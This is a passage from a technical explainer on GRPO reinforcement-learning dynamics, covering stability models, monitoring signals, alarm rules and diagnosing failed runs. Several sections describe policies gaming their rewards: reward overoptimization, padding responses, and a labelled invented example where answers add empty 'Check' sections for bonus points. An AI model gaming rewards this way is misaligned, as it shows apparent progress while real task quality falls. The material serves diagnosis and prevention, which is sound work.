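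The **KL weight** is best chosen last, because a strong penalty can hide a learning rate that is too high and limit what the model learns. With a reliable checker and fresh data, zero is a good starting value. A small penalty makes sense if training is asynchronous, a learned reward model supplies the scores, or the model is losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure. It is better to put $k_1$ in the reward, but GRPO implementations often put $k_3$ in the loss by default, so it helps to check the library's settings.

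## Predicting the reward curve with a differential equation

Teams usually find workable settings by trial and error, with some expensive failed runs. An equation that predicted the reward curve from the learning rate, the group size and the age of the data could replace some of these trials. The nearly straight weight paths described earlier don't provide one, so several researchers have modelled the reward directly, treating the policy's success rate as a single number that changes over time.

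### Where the success rate settles

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the long-run result of GRPO on a single prompt with binary rewards. The analysis leaves out clipping and divides training into rounds. In each round, the current success rate $p$ determines the advantages, and the optimizer finds the best policy for those advantages under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The next round starts from that policy.

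At a success rate of $p$, GRPO gives right answers an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and wrong ones $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The gap between the two is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, so the success rate after round $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

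where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's success rate. (Mroueh adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

The exponential is always greater than 1, so every round ends with a success rate above $p_{\text{ref}}$. Any *fixed point*, a success rate that another round leaves unchanged, must therefore also be above $p_{\text{ref}}$. With $p_{\text{ref}}=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, the success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.75, then falls to 0.72 and 0.70 and settles at 0.68. It overshoots at first because the advantage gap is wider at 0.20 than at 0.68.

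Near that fixed point, each round cuts the remaining distance to about 39% of what it was. With other settings, the distance can grow. If $p_{\text{ref}}=0.001$ and $\beta=5$, the success rate jumps to 0.35, falls back to 0.0015, jumps to 0.14 and never settles.

Those penalties are much stronger than the usual ones. The advantage gap is never below 2, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The fixed point is then practically 1 for any prompt the policy could realistically solve.

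Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with $\beta=0.1$, and average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The theory predicts an increase, but 37.5% is far below the fixed point. One reason is that the optimizer took ten gradient steps per batch instead of finding the best policy. Questions that the model never solved at the start barely improved, as the theory predicts. Success on some other questions fluctuated, but Mroueh estimated each rate from 50 samples, so the estimates can be off by 7 percentage points by chance.

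### Momentum as inertia, old data as lost damping

Ghosh and colleagues take the fixed point $p^*$ from Mroueh and ask how the reward approaches it. Their main assumption is that the average reward $p$ summarizes the whole policy, so that two policies with the same reward will improve in the same way. Let $e=p-p^*$ be the distance from the fixed point. Close to it, each update pulls the reward back in proportion to $e$. An optimizer with momentum also repeats a fraction $\mu$ of its previous step, so

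$$e_{k+1}-e_k=-\eta K e_k+\mu\,(e_k-e_{k-1})$$

where $k$ counts updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the *stiffness*, the strength of the pull per unit of distance.

To turn this into a differential equation, treat $e$ as a smooth function of time, with one update per unit of time. Then $e_{k+1}$ is about $e+\dot e+\tfrac12\ddot e$ and $e_{k-1}$ is about $e-\dot e+\tfrac12\ddot e$, where one dot means the rate of change and two dots mean the acceleration. Substituting gives

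$$\frac{1+\mu}{2}\,\ddot e+(1-\mu)\,\dot e+\eta K e=0$$

The same equation describes a weight on a spring moving through a thick liquid. The first term is inertia, the second is damping from the liquid's drag, and the third is the spring's pull. Raising the momentum coefficient from 0 to 0.9 cuts the damping from 1 to 0.1.

If the responses are $\tau$ updates old, the spring force depends on where the reward was $\tau$ updates ago, so it keeps pushing after the reward has reached its target. For a short delay, $e(t-\tau)$ is about $e-\tau\dot e+\tfrac12\tau^2\ddot e$. Substituting this into the spring term subtracts $\eta K\tau$ from the damping and adds $\tfrac12\eta K\tau^2$ to the inertia.

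The last ingredient is chance. A group of responses gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, so each update also moves the reward by a small random amount. A *stochastic differential equation* combines a fixed rule of motion with a continuous series of random kicks. It therefore predicts an average curve and the typical size of the wobbles around it. The full model is

$$\frac{1+\mu+\eta K\tau^2}{2}\,\ddot e+(1-\mu-\eta K\tau)\,\dot e+\eta K e=\eta\sqrt{\frac DG}\;\xi(t)$$

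where $\xi(t)$ stands for the random kicks, $D$ sets their strength and $G$ is the group size.

The group size $G$ appears only in the noise, so the model predicts the same average reward curve for every $G$. Near the fixed point, the variance of the reward is proportional to $1/G$, so going from 4 responses per prompt to 16 halves the standard deviation. The variance is also inversely proportional to the damping and should grow as the data gets older.

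Group size also affects the average reward curve, not only the noise around it. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average push from GRPO is proportional to the average standard deviation of rewards within a group, and small groups more often have a standard deviation of zero. On a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, the average push is about 41% weaker with groups of 4 than with groups of 16. The average curve should therefore rise more slowly with very small groups, especially on hard prompts.

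### How much delay the model allows

The damping in the equation reaches zero when $\eta K\tau=1-\mu$. With a longer delay it becomes negative, and oscillations grow instead of dying out. Ghosh and colleagues set $\tau$ equal to the refresh interval, which is the number of updates between renewals of the sampling policy. Their condition for instability is therefore

$$\text{learning rate}\times\text{stiffness}\times\text{refresh interval}>1-\text{momentum}$$

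The *damping ratio* shows how the curve behaves below this threshold:

$$\zeta=\frac{1-\mu-\eta K\tau}{\sqrt{2\eta K\,(1+\mu+\eta K\tau^2)}}$$

When the damping ratio is above 1, the reward approaches its final level smoothly. When the ratio is between 0 and 1, the reward overshoots that level and oscillates around it with shrinking amplitude. The table uses a momentum of 0.9, and the product of the learning rate and the stiffness is 0.001.

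| Delay (updates) | Damping | Damping ratio | Predicted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.62 | Smooth |
| 25 | 0.075 | 1.06 | Barely smooth |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.53 | Overshoots by 14% of the starting distance |
| 75 | 0.025 | 0.20 | Swings many times |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Swings forever |

The threshold of 100 updates is approximate, because the derivation assumes that the delay is much shorter than the *relaxation time*, roughly how long the reward takes to close most of its distance to the fixed point. Without delay, that time is $(1-\mu)/(\eta K)$, or 100 updates in the example. The threshold is therefore always the delay that equals the relaxation time, where the assumption no longer holds. Solving the equation with the true delay instead of the short-delay approximation gives a threshold of about 148 updates.

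Applying the formula to a real run adds further uncertainty. When a trainer splits a batch into mini-batches, the first update uses fresh data and only the last has the full delay, so the average delay is about half the refresh interval. The importance ratio should also reduce the effect of the delay. Averaged over old responses, correctly weighted gradients equal the gradient of the *current* success rate, and only the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage is out of date. The differential equation instead delays the entire pull, which is closer to a run where the software omits the importance ratio.

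The formula also assumes an optimizer that adds momentum on top of each full gradient step. Adam, the usual choice, instead averages recent gradients and gives the newest one a weight of $1-\mu$. This factor cancels the $1-\mu$ on the other side of the threshold. If the product of 0.001 were calculated with Adam's learning rate, the limit would be 1,000 updates instead of 100.

In the model, a delay of 25 updates reduces damping, which should shorten the relaxation time from about 100 updates to 75. This conflicts with the asynchronous runs by Li and colleagues described earlier, in which allowing older data slowed learning.

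### A test with eight possible answers

Ghosh and colleagues tested the threshold on a toy policy with eight possible answers and fixed rewards. They computed the average update exactly, so the test had no sampling noise. They measured a stiffness of 0.12 in a stable run without momentum, then set the momentum to 0.8 and the learning rate to 0.3. These values put the predicted threshold at 0.2/(0.3 × 0.12), or about 5.6 updates.

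As the refresh interval increased, the smooth curve developed an overshoot and then repeated oscillations. In runs that also varied the learning rate, the border between smooth and oscillating curves lay almost exactly on the predicted line at low learning rates and long refresh intervals, with no fitted constants.

But according to the model's damping ratio, oscillations should start well before that line and grow without limit beyond it. No run in the test diverged. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the swings stay bounded because the reward can't exceed that of the best answer. Another possible explanation is the failed assumption, since with the true delay even the linear equation is still stable at the line.

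Ghosh and colleagues attribute the late start of the oscillations to the approximate treatment of delay. That can't be the whole explanation, because the damping ratio for these settings is 0.56 even without delay, so the model predicts an overshoot at every refresh interval. The toy policy had no overshoot at short intervals. The error may come from the stiffness value, which they measured early in a run but applied near the fixed point.

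The test supports using the product of learning rate, stiffness and delay as a rough guide to when oscillations begin in a very simple policy, but not as a sharp limit beyond which training fails. Supervised training gives another reason to treat such limits with caution. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small transformer by gradient descent and found several directions in which the loss surface was 5% to 14% more curved than the linear stability limit allows. The curvature along the actual step stayed at the limit, so the higher curvature in other directions wasn't a sign of divergence.

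### Fits to language-model training

The evidence from language models concerns smooth curves only. Ghosh and colleagues trained Nemotron-Mini-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics. They used LoRA adapters, groups of 4 and 16, and two random seeds. To each average reward curve they fitted

$$R(t)=R_\infty-(R_\infty-R_0)(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

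where $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ the final level and $\omega$ the speed. The fits accounted for at least 91% of the variation in training reward in all six cases ($R^2\ge0.91$). On held-out questions $R^2$ was 0.92 to 0.98 with groups of 16, but most of the fits with groups of 4 gave only 0.55 to 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weaker fits to sparse data, because they evaluated the models only every 100 updates.

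Earlier work fitted a simpler *saturating law*, $R_\infty(1-e^{-t/T})$, with a timescale $T$ that grows as the 0.3 power of model size, so doubling the model size makes $T$ 23% longer. The oscillator gives the same exponential approach when damping is strong, but it doesn't explain the exponent of 0.3, which still comes from fitting past runs. The oscillator also includes a slow start. The training curves began slowly, sped up and then levelled off, whereas the saturating law rises fastest at the first update.

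Inertia probably doesn't explain that slow start. The fitted curve applies only when the damping ratio is exactly 1, but Ghosh and colleagues describe their runs as far above 1. With momentum 0.9 and little delay, improvement would be fastest at update 19 if the ratio were 1. With stronger damping, the effect of inertia would fade within about ten updates, so a slow start that lasts much longer must have another cause.

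The final level is also hard to interpret. These runs used a KL penalty of 0.005, for which Mroueh's fixed point is almost 1. If the reward levels off clearly below 1, the cause is probably something else, such as prompts that the policy never solves.

The training curves for groups of 4 and 16 responses levelled off at similar rewards, and the larger groups varied less between runs. But accuracy on other tests sometimes differed between the two group sizes. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the training problems, the DeepSeek 7B model's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 40.3% with groups of 4 but only to 30.8% with groups of 16, a gap far larger than the variation between the two seeds.

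All these runs used a learning rate low enough to stay well inside the stable region, so nobody has tested the predicted instability on a deep network. Ghosh and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

### The same shape without momentum

A high $R^2$ says little about the mechanism when a different mechanism produces a similar curve. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with no momentum, no delay and no KL penalty. Their policy chooses between a right and a wrong kind of answer. With a perfect checker, the success rate $p$ follows

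$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}$$

The policy gradient and the softmax each contribute a factor of $p(1-p)$, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers the exponent from 2 to 3/2. In the equation's exact solution, $(2p-1)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows at the constant rate $\eta/2$. For example, a policy that starts at a 5% success rate reaches 14%, 47%, 84% and 94% after successive equal periods of training. Growth is slow at both ends because right answers are rare at first and wrong answers are rare later.

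A curve with three adjustable constants can fit most rises of this kind, so fitting finished runs won't distinguish the two explanations. Their predictions differ more late in a run. If the reward approaches 1 exponentially, as in the oscillator, each tenfold cut in the error rate takes the same additional time. In the model by Rad and colleagues, the error eventually falls as $1/t^2$, so each tenfold cut requires about 3.2 times as many total updates. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the error falls only as $1/t$ and the factor is 10. Two other useful tests are fitting the first third of a run to predict the rest, and changing the momentum to see whether the slow start changes length.

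Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with errors deliberately added to the checker. As their equation predicts, accuracy improved when the checker accepted right answers more often than wrong ones and fell when it accepted wrong answers more often. This result supports the predicted direction of change, though many other models would predict the same.

The finite group also adds noise, with a size proportional to $1/\sqrt G$. This noise takes the form of the *Wright–Fisher process*, a standard model of chance in evolution, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. The oscillator has noise of the same size, but its spring pulls the reward back after every random change, whereas nothing in the Wright–Fisher process restores a variant that has disappeared. When the checker can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the average push is zero and chance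 alone determines which answers survive.

The process also predicts that variety disappears at the same rate as in the earlier example of a policy refitted to its own responses. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares this prediction with neural networks trained on samples from earlier networks. Its sequence generators lost variety more slowly than predicted because they also assigned probability to items absent from their training data. A language model may behave similarly under reinforcement learning.

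### Disturbing a run to see whether it recovers

A more direct way to study stability is to disturb training and measure the effect. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, with simulated robots and with GPT-2 models of 124 to 774 million parameters. They disturbed each run between 20% and 40% of the way through, for example by suddenly raising the learning rate, adding noise to the weights or distorting the gradients.

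On a simulated running task, a single learning-rate spike permanently ruined a PPO run, but SAC and TD3 survived the same spike. All three algorithms had earned similar rewards beforehand, so a smooth, rising reward curve would not have revealed this difference. In another comparison, a run took 113 steps to recover from reversed gradients, while a learning-rate spike and weight noise caused no measurable delay.

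Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs used ordinary next-token prediction, and they didn't test reinforcement learning on language models. Recovery could be harder when the model also writes the responses it learns from.

The same method could test the oscillator on a real policy. A team could save a checkpoint near the plateau, including the optimizer's state, and continue training from it twice, once normally and once after a brief learning-rate spike. The difference between the two reward curves would show how quickly the policy recovers and whether it overshoots. With the settings in the table, the oscillator predicts a smooth return over roughly 100 updates when the data is fresh, and an overshoot of about 14% when the data is 50 updates old. The spike should disturb the policy only slightly, because the equation describes only small movements around the fixed point. The test would also need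 several repeats, since random variation in the reward could easily hide a 14% overshoot.

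## Reading the warning signs and finding the cause

No equation yet predicts when a language-model run will fail, so people judge runs from their logs. Several causes can produce the same pattern in the logs, and healthy runs sometimes show it too. It therefore helps to log several signals that don't all miss the same problems.

| Signal | How to compute it | What a change suggests | What it misses |
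|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Accuracy on problems kept out of training, with fixed prompts, sampling settings and checker | A lasting fall means that the policy is getting worse or the test has changed | Small changes: with 200 problems and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 points |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation of rewards within each group, and the shares of all-right and all-wrong groups | A fall means that fewer prompts are teaching the policy anything | Whether the remaining differences reflect the task |
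| Entropy | Average token entropy over the sampled responses | A fall means narrowing or fewer mistakes; a rise together with length can mean that responses are breaking down | Reasoning that ignores the prompt (template collapse) |
| Response length | Median length and the share of responses cut off at the limit, for right and wrong answers separately | A surge can mean padding, loops or harder thinking | Short answers that exploit the reward |
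| Gradient norm | Length of the whole gradient vector before any cap | A spike means that an update is unusually large or noisy; a value near zero means little signal | Steady progress towards the wrong goal |
| KL divergence | Average log ratio between the policy and the reference on sampled tokens | A jump means that the policy has changed abruptly | Engine mismatch, as VeXact's comparison runs showed |
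| Sampler–trainer gap | Difference in log probability between the two engines under identical weights, with its median and largest values | A shifted median suggests a software fault; growing extremes suggest numerical trouble | Data that is merely old |
| Correct-answer diversity | Chance that two correct responses to a prompt use different solutions | A fall means mode collapse | Everything on prompts with fewer than two correct responses |

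An average over the whole batch can hide a problem in a small part of it. Suppose 2% of tokens come after a tool call, and the average size of their log ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.20. If it stays at 0.02 for the other tokens, the overall average rises only to 0.024. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this pattern in agents that use tools. The 95th percentile of the log ratio's size grew steadily in text after tool calls, while loss, reward, entropy and average KL stayed flat. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

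Those experiments were small and short, and the post gives no threshold for concern. They are a good reason to log high percentiles separately for text before and after tool calls, but not to stop a run because one of these percentiles is rising.

### How far ahead the signals warn

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, claims that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These signs appear in entropy, the average and spread of the reward, KL from the reference policy, the gradient norm and the share of badly formatted responses. Verma advises setting limits before the run and acting as soon as a signal crosses one. Suggested starting limits include entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row and KL above about 0.5.

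This is one author's experience with runs on one or a few GPUs, and Verma doesn't say how many healthy runs crossed the same limits. Without that number, you can't tell whether crossing a limit predicts failure or happens in most runs.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, counted both detections and false alarms for one kind of collapse. The July 2026 study trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as agents, mainly on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. Because successes were rare, Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation. At each step the agent predicted features such as its location, and a program gave the prediction a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent then received

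$$r_t=\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

These rewards look harmless. Over an episode of $T$ steps they add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, which can't exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within a group, and when every attempt in a group fails, the prediction rewards supply most of the variation. Write $d_i$ for the change in score at step $i$, $\bar d$ for its average and $\sigma_d$ for its standard deviation. If penalties for invalid actions vary much less, the advantage is

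$$\hat A_i\approx\frac{\lambda(d_i-\bar d)}{\lambda\,\sigma_d}=\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\sigma_d}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so making the reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed. (The advantages could get this large because the software pooled every step of four attempts, up to 200 samples, when it computed the standard deviation.)

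The policy learned to go where the next observation was easy to predict. It then completed fewer tasks, which produced more all-fail groups and gave the prediction reward more influence. On the 4-billion-parameter model, success peaked at 34% around step 25, began to decline steadily around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, predictions were perfect and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and usually repeated its previous action. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent, so a log of formatting errors would have shown an improvement.

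Wang then removed one ingredient at a time. Without division by the standard deviation, success averaged 51.6% over the last six checks, about the same as ordinary GRPO with no prediction reward (49.5%). Dropping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. These comparisons are good evidence for the mechanism, though most runs used a single seed and all the main runs used Qwen3 models.

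### Testing a fixed alarm rule

Wang's alarm goes off once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episode length has reached 95% of its limit. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze the rule, and applied it once to fourteen others. The alarm went off before all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. It also went off in one of the eleven runs that didn't collapse, but that alarm may not have been false, because the run later scored below the baseline average in a larger test.

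Three collapses are too few to establish a detection rate. Detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in eleven is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 41% (both at 95% confidence). Wang had also used two of the healthy runs to choose the form of the rule. At least five runs that collapsed after the test date were never checked against the rule.

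A warning 13 steps ahead may also come too late. Wang counted those steps back from the point where success had permanently fallen to almost nothing. In the 4-billion-parameter run above, the decline started about 40 steps before that point, so performance may already have been falling when the warning came.

Entropy alone would have been a poor warning sign. It dropped to 0.095 in a run that was doing well and to 0.094 in another that never collapsed. In a third run, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. All three values are below Verma's suggested floor of 0.10, although Wang doesn't report whether they stayed there for ten steps.

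The rule worked because Wang knew which failure to look for and could directly measure the behaviour that caused it. Most runs have no prediction accuracy to log. Two 8-billion-parameter runs in the study also collapsed while learning the same predictions through a supervised loss, and the rule didn't cover them because their episodes didn't run to the limit.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether general-purpose monitors could do as well on many kinds of failure. They collected 100 failed runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. The failures included sharp increases in KL divergence, collapsed rewards and lasting jumps in the loss.

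In one test, each monitor saw a stretch of the log that ended shortly before the failure. When the log stopped 2% of the training budget before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it stopped 10% before, they did so 61% to 67% of the time.

The second test was closer to real monitoring. Each monitor checked a run up to four times and could raise one alarm, with a threshold set to allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

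| Monitor | Failures caught | Budget saved per failed run | Budget lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spike | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 11% | 16% |
| Best language model | 36% | 7% | 15% |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 41% | 20% | 17% |

Zhao and colleagues excluded a KL threshold that caught 51%, because they had used KL to label 38 of the failures.

Stopping a run at every alarm would waste compute even with the best of these monitors. In the test set, it would have saved the compute of 20 full runs among the 100 failures but cut 34 full runs' worth of training from the 200 healthy ones. It would break even only if about 46% of runs failed. If one run in ten fails, fewer than one alarm in five is correct. The results mix several kinds of training, so the rates for reinforcement learning alone could differ.

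An alarm is still useful if the team responds by saving a checkpoint, running a larger evaluation and reading some model outputs, which disrupts training much less than stopping a healthy run. A team that already suspects a particular failure can do better by logging the quantity that drives it, as Wang did.

### When reward rises but held-out quality falls

A rising training reward and a falling held-out score need their own diagnosis, because the optimizer may be working perfectly. The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimized policies against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the original model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple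 curve fitted the original model's score:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so optimizing beyond that distance makes the policy worse.

Checking answers with a program doesn't remove the problem if the reward includes anything besides correctness. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In Wang's runs, prediction accuracy rose to 100% as task success fell to zero. This is a related but slightly different failure, because the total reward also fell and GRPO's rescaling was the cause. Neither source provides a modern version of the 2022 curve for verifiable rewards, so we have no good basis for predicting how far a policy can safely move.

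The same pattern on a dashboard can come from at least four causes:

- The policy has found responses that the reward overrates. Verma's examples include repetitive text that collects points for length, keywords or format.
- Training and testing present the prompt differently. Verma's clue is a format-error rate that is high in testing and zero in training.
- The policy is learning to copy text it didn't write, because the loss includes the output of tools. Its responses then start to recite retrieved passages.
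- The policy has improved on the training problems but not on others.

Two checks can separate these causes. The first is to grade a few hundred training responses with the held-out checker. If the reward is high but the checker marks many of them wrong, the reward or one of the two programs is at fault. If the reward and the checker agree, the second check is to run the held-out problems with the training prompt format and length limit. If the score recovers, the test setup caused the fall. If it stays low, the policy has probably specialized or lost some ability, and the next step is to compare results on individual problems from before and after the fall.

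A KL limit can't provide this diagnosis. In the experiments by Ma, Pu and colleagues described earlier, one run kept improving as it moved away from the reference. Updating the reference during a run makes KL even harder to interpret, because it no longer measures the total distance from the starting model. Verma prefers to keep the original reference and strengthen the penalty if the policy is drifting.

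### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with checks that are cheap and that could invalidate the later ones.

**Evaluation and reward code** are the first things to check, because a score that only appears to fall can lead to days of unnecessary debugging. Wang's evaluations during training used 32 games each. The 8-billion-parameter baseline averaged 32.8% over the last six, but the final model scored 45.0% on a fixed set of 140 games. Verma saw a ranking based on 36 test samples change when the test grew to 500. Testing two saved checkpoints on a larger set shows whether the score really fell. The reward code should also be tested on a few answers known to be right or wrong, including right answers in unusual formats.

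The next possible cause to check is **software mismatch**, which shows up in the gap between the two engines, especially its median and extremes. A recent change that made sampling faster may be the cause. When Verma sampled from a 4-bit version of the model, 18.6% of the token ratios fell outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Other ways to speed up sampling, such as reusing stored calculations for a shared prompt, shouldn't change the probabilities.

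A run that crashes immediately usually has a wrong setting or a software fault, but matching the symptom to a list of known failures isn't enough to identify the cause. Verma blames one kind of first-step crash on using GRPO's clipping range of 0.2 with GSPO, which needs a much narrower one. But clipping has no effect on the first update if the training and inference engines compute the same token probabilities. Checking the engines and the initial loss would be safer than changing the clipping range based on the symptom alone.

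The third check is the **learning signal**. The log should include the shares of all-right and all-wrong groups and each part of the reward, so that you can recompute the advantages using correctness alone. If large advantages drop to zero in many groups, something other than correctness is driving those groups' updates. This test would have exposed the problem with Wang's prediction reward long before success reached zero.

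**Data age and step size** come fourth because testing them requires new training. The cleanest test restores the model and optimizer state from a checkpoint saved before the decline and starts two branches. One branch repeats the original settings, and the other makes a single update per batch or uses half the learning rate. If only the second avoids the decline, large or stale updates are part of the problem, but they may not be its source, because smaller steps slow down almost every kind of instability. Verma describes runs with a constant learning rate that were stable for about 80 steps and then collapsed, and recommends lowering the rate over time.

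**Diversity** is usually the last thing to check because measuring it takes many samples per prompt and it seldom explains a sudden loss of accuracy. It is worth checking earlier when accuracy is steady but pass@k is falling, or when the model is meant to offer several different solutions.

### Continue, roll back or restart

Wang's experiments suggest that waiting is a poor response to a confirmed collapse. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy didn't recover in 120 further steps. In another run, Wang gradually reduced the prediction reward to zero, but the policy collapsed before the reduction was complete and didn't recover. Wang also resumed a collapsed run without dividing by the standard deviation. Omitting that division from the start had prevented collapse, but omitting it afterward left success at zero at all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. By then every group failed, so the policy had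 no success reward to learn from.

Entropy recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 after the collapses, but task success did not recover, so a return to normal entropy doesn't show that a policy has recovered. Removing the prediction reward early, while success was still improving, avoided the collapse and left success at 40.1%.

A success rate that falls to zero can recover. One 8-billion-parameter run, which learned the predictions through a supervised loss, failed every task at three consecutive checks between steps 20 and 30, then recovered without intervention and scored 85.0% in the final test. Another run with the same recipe but a different seed stayed at zero for 130 steps. These results support waiting briefly when the cause is unknown and the collapse comes early in training, provided the team keeps the earlier checkpoints.

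Continuing is reasonable when the fall was a measurement error or is within the noise of a larger test. If the policy was healthy at some checkpoint and the team can remove the cause from there, rolling back preserves the earlier training. Restarting is better when a fault has affected every checkpoint from the beginning, as a wrong prompt format or a loss on tool output might. Wang didn't test returning to an earlier checkpoint, so the case for rolling back is inferred from the fact that early treatment worked and late treatment failed.

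The choice also depends on which checkpoints the team has saved. A full disk can crash a run, so Verma recommends keeping only the two latest checkpoints on the training disk and copying checkpoints to other storage. If the software saves every 20 steps and a warning comes 40 steps after the trouble began, both local checkpoints may already be damaged, and the team would need an earlier copy.

### An invented example

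Suppose a team is training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and groups of 8. The team, the run and all its numbers are invented. A correct answer earns 1 point, and any response with a section headed "Check" earns another 0.2. After 400 steps the log looks like this:

| Signal | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Held-out accuracy (500 problems) | 58% | 51% |
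| Median response length | 900 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| Entropy | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gradient norm | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| KL per token | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Largest 1% of engine gaps | above 0.05 | above 0.05 |

None of the usual warning signs has appeared, but the drop in held-out accuracy is probably real, because it is a little over twice its standard error of about 3 points.

Truncation explains only a small part of the fall in the held-out score. Responses have grown longer, and the test cuts them off at 2,000 tokens, while training allows 4,000. When the team retests both checkpoints with the longer limit, they score 59% and 53%. The engine gap hasn't changed either.

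Splitting the reward into its parts shows that accuracy on the training problems fell from 60% to 53%, while the share of responses with a "Check" section rose from 20% to 90%. This raised the average bonus from 0.04 to 0.18 per response, which more than made up for the lost correct answers. The team reads 30 responses and finds that most of the "Check" sections just repeat the answer.

The bonus also has more influence than its size suggests, for the same reason as Wang's prediction reward. If all 8 answers in a group are wrong but two contain the section, those two each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two correct answers would get.

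The learning rate could still be the real cause, with the extra sections a side effect. To find out, the team starts two branches from step 300 and runs each for 100 steps:

| Branch from step 300 | Held-out accuracy | Responses with a "Check" section |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 53% | 90% |
| Bonus kept, learning rate halved | 55% | 55% |
| Bonus removed, learning rate unchanged | 62% | 18% |

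Halving the learning rate slowed the spread of the sections but didn't stop accuracy from falling. Removing the bonus stopped the decline, and a second run of that branch with a different seed reached 61%.

The team rolls back to step 300 and continues the branch without the bonus. It also decides against giving the bonus only to correct answers, because in groups where every answer is right, the bonus would again be the only difference in reward between responses. If the longer limit had restored the score, the team could have corrected the test and continued from step 400. If both branches had declined, it would have tried step 200 next, and restarted only if no checkpoint gave a healthy branch.
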